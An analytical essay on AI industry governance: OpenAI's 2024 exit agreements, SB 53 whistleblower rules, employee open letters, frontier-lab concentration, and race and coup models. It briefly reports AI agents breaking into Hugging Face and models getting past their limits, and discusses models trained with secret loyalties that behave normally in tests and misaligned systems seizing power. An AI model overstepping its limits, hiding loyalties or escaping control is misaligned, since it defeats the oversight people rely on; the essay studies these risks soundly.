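Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing a lot of money if they explained why. Kelsey Piper obtained the company's exit documents and described in Vox how they worked.

1. OpenAI often paid employees mostly in equity, and they assumed that it was theirs for good once it had vested.
2. When they left, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage from Piper's first report that Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.
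3. A separation letter told them to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.
4. When one former employee still refused, OpenAI changed the threat. He could keep his equity, but he couldn't take part in the occasional sales at which staff turned theirs into cash.

The last threat was almost as strong as the one it replaced, because OpenAI was a private company. Someone with $2 million of equity they can't sell isn't much better off than someone who has lost it, at least until the company goes public.

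Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's criticisms. Altman apologised the next day, saying he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 22 May Vox published documents that made his account harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that let OpenAI cancel vested equity and choose who could sell. Jason Kwon, who had signed the separation letter, said the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

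Altman may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents, but his signature means that the threat was official policy rather than the personnel department acting on its own.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, CNBC reported. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI said it expected former employees to continue selling their equity at the same price as everyone else, but Vox noted that it hadn't committed to letting critics sell.

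The leak got results in six days and achieved much more than the resignations had. The documents were specific, and OpenAI couldn't dismiss them as one person's opinion. They also concerned the pay of every current employee, including those unsympathetic to the critics, so the company had an urgent reason to reassure its staff.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Former staff could now criticise OpenAI, but they still couldn't reveal confidential information. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name.

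The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning or punishing criticism about risks, to allow open discussion as long as trade secrets were protected, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public when no such channel existed or the channel had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They also doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could hold the companies to account.

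Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. But Platformer noted that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more. The complaint has held up fairly well, since the New Yorker later gave a similar account of Microsoft's release in India, with contributions from Jacob Hilton, another signatory.

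### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses the letter's main complaint by protecting some reports of dangers where no law has been broken. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table is based on the statute and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| Who | Protected reports | Protected channels |
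|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Breaches of the law, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported critical incident or a failure to follow the company's published framework | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The same, plus a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it is legal | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague responsible for such risks who can investigate |
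| Contractors and outside evaluators | None under SB 53 | None |

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

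An OpenAI employee worried about the suspicious activity of June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, might have struggled to meet this test. If she worked on safety, she needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger was on this scale. An attack on one company probably wouldn't do $1 billion of damage, so she would have had to argue that the same behaviour could do so elsewhere. If she worked on an unrelated product, she could safely report only what she reasonably believed was a breach of the law. SB 53 would not have protected a contractor at all, and it probably doesn't protect embedded evaluators unless the lab employs them.

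The list of channels leaves out journalists and the public, so SB 53 wouldn't protect someone who leaked papers as OpenAI's former staff did. The law may do more for reporting inside the companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. According to Tech Policy Press, officers and directors must receive the disclosures and the company's responses at least quarterly, except where a disclosure accuses them personally. In 2023, such reports would have given OpenAI's outside directors a regular source of information besides Altman.

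The penalties for retaliation are weak. California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages, which is probably a stronger deterrent. SB 53 was tougher before legislators amended it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed contractors from its protections and cut the maximum civil penalty for violating the bill's other requirements from $10 million to $1 million.

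Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections aren't good enough as written but could be if the state interprets them generously. Much depends on which employees count as responsible for critical incidents, a phrase that might cover a few safety researchers or everyone who works on information security. Outsiders rarely see internal complaints that succeed, so it is hard to tell whether the law has changed anything yet.

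### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They don't ask anyone to slow down now. They mainly worry that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an unpredictable amount.

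On the first day, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. By 2 August it had 1,324, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). They were still a minority of the industry, since OpenAI alone had about 4,500 employees earlier that year. But about three-quarters of the first-day signatories gave their names, so speaking up evidently felt much safer than in 2024.

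OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and said it made him more hopeful about humanity's survival. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would be better off if both held back, but neither wants to do so alone. A cross-company letter helps a little because it shows each lab that its rivals' staff share its worries.

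The endorsements required almost nothing of the companies, because the letter's demand was for government action. The pauses of August and September mostly followed security failures, and each company decided on its own to pause. The letter made it respectable for executives to talk about slowing down, but there is little evidence that it slowed development.

In February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military uses of AI. They accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google still signed its deal with the Pentagon in April.

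### Guardians who own shares

An employee with shares gains when her company sells more and loses when it stops, so she isn't a neutral judge of whether it should stop. In 2023, their shares gave OpenAI's staff a strong reason to side with the chief executive against the board. Staff pressure since then has been most effective when it protected the staff's own equity. "Pacing the Frontier" is also fairly comfortable for a shareholder to sign, since a slowdown at every lab would hurt her shares less than one only at hers.

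Employees don't act only for money. Kahn's sources spoke to him even though they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Nobody else who sees the work as closely is neutral either, since executives also own shares.

The objection matters less for a leaked contract or a test result, which outsiders can check whoever supplied it, than for a petition about who should run the company. Outsiders can't tell how much a signatory's decision to sign was influenced by what they stand to gain. Employees are therefore more useful to a board when they supply facts than when they say who should lead.

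A stock market listing should make employees slightly freer to supply those facts. Once Anthropic's sale restrictions end, its staff will be able to sell vested shares on the open market, so OpenAI's second threat of 2024, to exclude people from company-arranged share sales, wouldn't work there.

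## How few companies build frontier AI, and why

A researcher who leaves OpenAI or Anthropic in protest has only a few other places to train frontier models, and nearly all of them depend on the same handful of chip makers. The number of companies that control AI differs so much depending on whether one counts labs, data centre owners or chip makers that a single figure would mislead.

### Measuring concentration

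Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 × 100), and ten equal companies score 1,000. Since 2023, the US merger guidelines have classified markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading labs were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

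| Lab | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The index of 2,219 is above the current threshold but below the old one. A market with about four and a half companies of equal size would have the same index (10,000 ÷ 2,219).

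Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use their chips for other things. But this hardly affects the conclusion. With five companies, the index can't fall below 2,000, and it would reach only about 2,800 if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four were at the bottom of theirs.

How the market is defined matters much more. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's share was 12.5%, the same five labs contribute only about 430 to an index of the whole world's AI compute. The higher figure reflects how evenly the leading labs divide compute among themselves, while the lower one also accounts for the large amount that other companies use.

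### Chips, clouds, capital, models and users

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for most of the steps between raw materials and finished models. In the table, the figures for AI chips and for ownership of AI compute are minimums calculated from the leading companies' shares.

| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
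| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, about 86% | At least 7,400 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Largest of three suppliers, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud services of all kinds | Top three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Top five companies, 71% | At least 1,000 |
| Use of models through OpenRouter | Largest provider, 19% | About 1,150 |
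| Number of models released in 2025 | Not given | About 490 |

Concentration is highest in hardware. Nvidia's position is probably less secure than the 86% figure suggests, because its top four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, and its biggest customers are designing their own chips. Epoch AI found that Google owns more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. But a company that designs its own chips still needs someone to make them, and the most advanced factories are nearly all in Taiwan.

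The supply of some raw materials is even more concentrated. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for such a material would hardly matter. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 0.1%. But without gallium, nobody could make the chip. In 2024, China banned gallium exports to the United States.

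Data centres are less concentrated than chips, but their ownership has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, mostly from companies in this group.

Nobody seems to have calculated an index for capital, but OpenAI's March 2026 fundraising and the SpaceX and Anthropic listings brought in about $315 billion in nine months. That total includes Anthropic's private share sale, and SpaceX will spend some of its portion on rockets. Google and Meta can fund much of their AI work with profits from their other businesses.

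The table's evidence is weakest for models, which look the least concentrated. The index of 490 comes from counting models, so a little-used model has the same weight as ChatGPT's. The count also includes 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, far more than the few companies at the highest level of capability could have produced. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, so its customers are people who like to switch, and its data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around one billion users, so the consumer market is probably much more concentrated than an index of 1,150 indicates.

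Concentration is much higher when measured by country instead of by company. Chinese organisations released 48% of the 2025 models and American ones 41%, and these two shares alone give a concentration index of about 4,000.

### Why so few companies can afford it

A lab has to train a model before it can sell access to it, and the training costs the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million. This gives large companies an advantage. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Running its models for customers cost $2.4 billion, leaving about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

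Suppose a rival spent the same $5.9 billion on this compute but had a tenth of Anthropic's sales. It would take in $1.63 billion and have about $1.4 billion left after the cost of serving customers, so it would be $4.5 billion short before paying any researchers. It would spend $3.64 on this compute for every dollar of sales, compared with about 36 cents for Anthropic. To cover the compute, it would need about $7 billion of sales in six months. The rival could train a cheaper model, but then it might not be at the frontier.

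This is the main argument of *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), the best-known economic study of the subject. Korinek and Vipra find economies of scale, meaning that each unit costs less as output grows, and economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies can. A single model can write software, answer legal questions and summarise accounts, so its owner spreads the cost of training over all these uses. Korinek and Vipra therefore consider whether the market for AI models might become a natural monopoly, which one company can serve more cheaply than several. They also discuss "tipping", where a small lead grows until one company has most of the market.

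Labs must also pay for much of their growth in advance. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, while many of its customers can reduce their usage or leave with little notice. A company that underestimates demand has to turn customers away, and if it overestimates, it pays for compute it doesn't need. Very few start-ups can find investors and suppliers willing to accept that risk on this scale.

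Money isn't always enough, because chips and electricity are scarce. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008. Akimitsu thinks access to electricity increasingly determines who can build data centres. Shortages favour companies that reserved capacity early. Even Anthropic, which has plenty of cash, told investors that it couldn't get as much compute as its customers wanted.

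Users may strengthen the leaders further by supplying data. If people's conversations help a company improve its AI model, the better model attracts more people, who supply more data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this process, in which the outcome depends on the ratio of how strongly new data improve an AI model to how fast old data lose their value. Several companies can coexist until this ratio passes a certain threshold, after which the industry moves towards monopoly. The paper argues that newer training methods, which rely on human feedback and on data generated by other AI models, have pushed the industry over the threshold. That is more a prediction of the mathematical model than a measurement, and it doesn't fit well with how often the leading lab has changed.

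Large companies can also absorb a potential competitor by hiring its staff. The buyer hires a start-up's founders and most of its researchers, and pays to license its technology so that the investors get some money back. The start-up still exists legally, and the buyer may avoid the review that a merger would face. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, a start-up that had been training its own large models. These deals matter because experienced researchers are scarce too, but they explain less of the concentration than the cost of compute does, since a well-funded newcomer can outbid Microsoft for 50 people much more easily than it can build a data centre.

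### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Labs that can't afford their own data centres have mostly relied on deals with cloud companies. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, ordered the companies behind three such partnerships to hand over documents. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

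The staff found that, besides shares, the cloud companies received rights to some of the labs' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to have exclusive access to products. They could also see technical and financial information that other companies couldn't, and might use it to build competing models. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies thought a partnership might end in a full takeover.

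The partnerships also required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the FTC's staff called "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the lab must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers, the investor risks $1 billion of cash plus the cost of supplying the computing. The lab gets the chips it needs but may struggle to switch suppliers later, because it has signed a long contract and adapted its software to the investor's chips.

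The FTC report doesn't claim that any of this was illegal, and it represents the views of the agency's staff, not its commissioners. It relies on documents from September 2024 or earlier. The commitments have since become much larger, as Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's restructuring show.

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's financial interest in the lab | What the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
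| Microsoft and OpenAI | Roughly 27% of the shares in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Google and Anthropic | Shares worth more than $100 billion; up to $20 billion of financing | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services by 2033 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Shares worth more than $100 billion; up to $15 billion of financing | At least $110 billion of cloud services by 2036 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Bought shares privately in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services by 2033 |
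| Broadcom and Anthropic | Bought shares privately in November 2026; up to $42 billion of financing | About $161 billion of rent for Google-designed chips over five years |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | None known | Up to $120.5 billion of computing into 2029 |

The share values come from The Tech Portal and are based on Anthropic's offer price. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports the financing, relaying a Fortune report. Nvidia, AMD and the chip maker TSMC also bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, so Anthropic's owners now include companies from nearly every stage of its supply chain.

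Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts for computing services, even if it doesn't use them. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that these minimums total $276.2 billion, or about 31% of everything Anthropic has promised to spend. If Anthropic had bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, for example, it would still have to pay the other $30 billion of the minimum.

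The FTC's description of circular spending no longer fits these deals well. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than eight times as much with Amazon. Anthropic will have to get most of that money from customers and other investors. Amazon's investment seems to have won it a very large customer and been highly profitable in itself.

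The suppliers have less formal power than you'd expect from the size of these stakes. Amazon's nonvoting stake in Anthropic can't exceed 12%, and Amazon has neither a board seat nor the right to send an observer. Its influence comes from supplying the computers, which is also why Microsoft was so important to OpenAI in November 2023.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is the oddest, because SpaceX owns xAI, a direct competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and either company could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the right to leave now starts early in 2027. From then on, Musk could take a large amount of compute away from a rival within three months. SpaceX would lose about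 $37 billion a year in revenue, which is a good reason not to do it, but Anthropic would be uncomfortable relying on that in a serious dispute.

Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. It can run its models on four families of chip, made by or for Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and it plans to lease more computing capacity directly instead of through cloud companies. This should help it bargain, and it gives the FTC staff less reason to worry about labs that can't switch suppliers. But the biggest direct lease is for chips that Google designed, so Anthropic will still be using a competitor's technology.

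### Signs of real competition

No AI lab has pulled away from the others, which suggests that AI models are not becoming a monopoly. Zvi says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He thinks Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, then put it clearly ahead, "at least for now". Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by 47% in the third. Seasonal habits may explain part of that slowdown, but customers also appear to notice which model is best, and many can move their work quickly.

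There are also more competitors than leaders. In October 2024 Korinek and Vipra counted at least 14 companies offering frontier models, according to their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. They called the competition fierce but warned that it might not last. Two years later their warning has not come true, though two years isn't very long for an industry to consolidate.

Prices are also falling, but this is weaker evidence of competition than it first appears. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than the model it replaced. It also says that it made such cuts "while preserving our margins", so it may have passed on lower costs without giving up any profit per sale. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, which would probably be hard to do under intense price competition. Some of that margin has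 to pay for training, though, and Anthropic warns investors that competitors may force its prices down.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious challenge to the leading labs. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for models from American developers. These figures cover one month on one service, whose customers are probably unusually willing to try cheap models, but they show that many developers find open-weight models good enough for real work.

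Chinese developers have managed this with relatively little hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. A follower needs less compute than a leader because it knows which methods worked and can learn from the leaders' published research and from their models' answers. A shortage of compute is therefore more likely to stop a company from taking the lead than from entering the market.

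The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, and that lag determines how long a lab can charge a high price for something nobody else offers. If the lag is six months, a lab that releases a better model in January has until about July before customers can download a free model of similar quality and pay only for the computers to run it. To keep charging more, the lab needs another improvement by then. A short lag limits profits on older models, but it also pushes the leading labs to spend even more on the next one, which few companies can afford. Most people who download a large model still have to rent chips to run it, often from the same cloud companies.

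### Where the bottlenecks are

Akimitsu argues that concentration is moderate among AI models but severe among the makers of chips and materials, so critics of AI companies are focusing on the wrong part of the industry. This is mostly right. No lab could replace ASML or TSMC within a few years, whereas customers routinely switch between labs' models. Nvidia is somewhat easier to avoid, but so far mainly for companies that can afford to design their own chips or rent Google's and Amazon's.

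But Akimitsu makes the model layer look more open than it is. His figures show that many companies can offer a useful model, not that many can build the best one. Only about five have the compute and money to compete at the top, and their score on compute is above the guidelines' threshold. The frontier is therefore concentrated, although these companies compete hard with one another.

The cloud companies fall in between. Their index is below 1,800, and Anthropic and OpenAI can each buy from several of them, which shows that there is some competition for large customers. But the index treats suppliers and labs as separate, and they are becoming less so. Google builds its own frontier models, supplies chips and data centres to Anthropic, and owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. It therefore gains if either its own lab or Anthropic succeeds, and no measure of market share captures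 this.

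## Whether concentration makes AI more dangerous

About five companies can build the best AI models, and people who worry about AI disagree over whether that is too few or too many. Critics of the technology industry object to what a few companies can do with ordinary commercial power, while some researchers fear that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Others think that every extra developer makes a disaster more likely. Defenders of wide access answer that restricting AI to a few organizations would itself make society more fragile. High prices, the usual complaint about concentrated markets, are rarely part of this debate.

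### Power over work, research and policy

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), a report from a research group critical of the industry, argues that the push to put AI into everything gives AI companies power "that goes far beyond their deep pockets". Employers and governments use AI on people who never chose it. For example, a welfare office might use a model to assess claims, and claimants would have to accept the results. AI Now also argues that talk of AGI, national competition and inevitable progress draws attention away from market concentration.

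Karen Hao compares the companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take data and creative work that other people made, underpay the people who sort it, and employ so many AI researchers that they influence what the public learns about the technology. She also argues that they justify this by claiming a civilising mission, as the old empires did.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson support this argument with the history of early industrial Britain, where output grew for decades before most workers' wages rose much. They credit the later improvement partly to unions and political reform. They think AI could also raise output long before it raises wages, because the companies building it decide whether to make tools that help workers or replace them. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $40,000 and can buy a system that does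 the same work for $35,000. The firm saves $5,000 and the clerk loses her income until she finds another job, while society gains very little. Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation".

Companies can influence policy more easily when there are few of them. If a proposed rule would cost the industry $10 billion, each of five equal companies could save $2 billion by defeating it, so each has good reason to pay for lobbyists. If there were a thousand equal companies, each would save only $10 million and would rather let the others pay. Personal quarrels also matter more when there are few companies. After the Musk trial, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that a "remarkably small group" of people, and the feuds between them, still do much to determine AI's future (*OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

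The best reply is that many of these harms don't depend on the number of companies. A hundred suppliers of welfare software would give claimants no more say than five, and stronger competition might push employers to replace clerks sooner. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept much of this, since they mainly want workers and voters to have more power. The companies also don't always want the same policies. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, Google signed a deal. Anthropic had less influence over military policy because the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Whether that is reassuring depends on who one thinks should set the terms.

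The argument about lobbying and research is therefore a reason to worry about concentration specifically, while the argument about jobs is mostly about how companies use AI. Neither argument depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is now.

### How a small group could seize power

At the same trial, Dorothy Lund of Columbia Law School said it was odd that for-profit companies, and not a government, were developing such an important technology. But handing it to a government would also create dangers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, such as heads of government or heads of AI companies, seize power even in an established democracy.

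Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs help from many people, who can refuse to give it. A general needs soldiers, and a president who ignores an election result needs officials and police. OpenAI's staff had similar power over the company's directors in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave. They would not have had that power if AI systems had been doing their jobs.

Plots would also be easier to hide if AI systems did most of the work. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of giving the plot away. A plot of 500 people then stays secret less than 1% of the time, but a plot of ten stays secret about 90% of the time. AI systems doing the work of the other 490 wouldn't leak the plot to journalists unless someone had trained them to report crimes.

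Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen and propose safeguards against each.

| Route to power | What the group would do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader even when he breaks the law | Rules that government AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup; several independent suppliers for critical systems |
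| Secret loyalty | Train a model to serve its makers while it behaves normally in tests, then sell it to the army or the government | Outside audits of models and their training; security that stops insiders from tampering |
| Exclusive access | Keep far better tools for hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design than anyone else has | Monitoring of how staff use models; sharing the strongest capabilities with several institutions |

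Concentration matters most when it gives one group exclusive access to the most capable models. If five labs have similar models, four of them can help detect or resist an attack by the fifth. Nobody could do that if one lab were far ahead, or if a government merged them all into a single national project. Buying from several suppliers helps only if they are independent, and Google's large stake in Anthropic shows that two labs can be less separate than they look.

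The companies' existing rules offer little protection against a chief executive who wants to build a secret loyalty into a model. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, but its powers over models that stay inside the company are less clear, and the plan wouldn't require releasing anything. At SpaceX, the directors can't dismiss Musk. Such an executive would still need some engineers to help, or at least not to notice, but fewer as AI took over more of the research.

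One objection is that AI systems aren't reliable enough to trust with a coup. Several companies paused work in 2026 because their models had got past their limits, and someone plotting a coup would face the same problem with higher stakes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who tried this would "make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power". The plotter would have to rely on the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. That risk should deter a sensible plotter, but everyone else would still be in danger if someone tried.

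Armies and governments also adopt technology slowly, and they would have to give a loyal AI control of weapons and offices before it could use them. This is a good objection to the robot army scenario but a weaker one to the exclusive access scenario, because a group with much better hacking tools could use them without anyone's permission. The whole argument rests on scenarios, so nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are. The proposed audits and monitoring would be worth having anyway, because they would also catch ordinary theft and misuse. Sharing the strongest capabilities is harder to justify, since each institution that gets them could lose or abuse them.

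### The race model

Someone who fears accidents more than coups may want fewer developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic argument for this view, using a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

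Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
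- It stops cutting when the two are equal, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win whether or not it cuts corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them. The reward for cutting corners doesn't increase.

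The result depends on what the teams know about one another. The figures below come from the model's formulas, with *e* = 0.5. Cutting corners helps a team a lot when *μ* is low, while skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is high.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
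| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the second team is, and adding teams usually narrows that gap.

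Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down, and that each team chooses its level of safety only once. So far, the AI industry doesn't fit the first assumption well, because the leading lab keeps changing and customers switch between labs. It might fit much better if one lab automated AI research before the others.

### Newer models of the race

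Recent work drops some of these assumptions and still finds that more competitors tend to increase the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that drops out would still be harmed if a rival finished. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for consolidation in some circumstances, though they also consider other remedies, such as regulating resources.

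Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With three labs, each keeps the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

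In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. When he instead assumes that each lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

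In Gan's model, a common limit on how much compute labs spend on this research reduces the risk far more than having fewer labs. Going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but a rule that binds all three cuts it by 69 points, to 6%. Under that rule, the labs take 69 months to get through the period instead of 18. If only one lab follows the rule, the risk falls only to 57%. In the model, a monopolist would slow down as much as labs under a common rule because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all of the danger. But it would also have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

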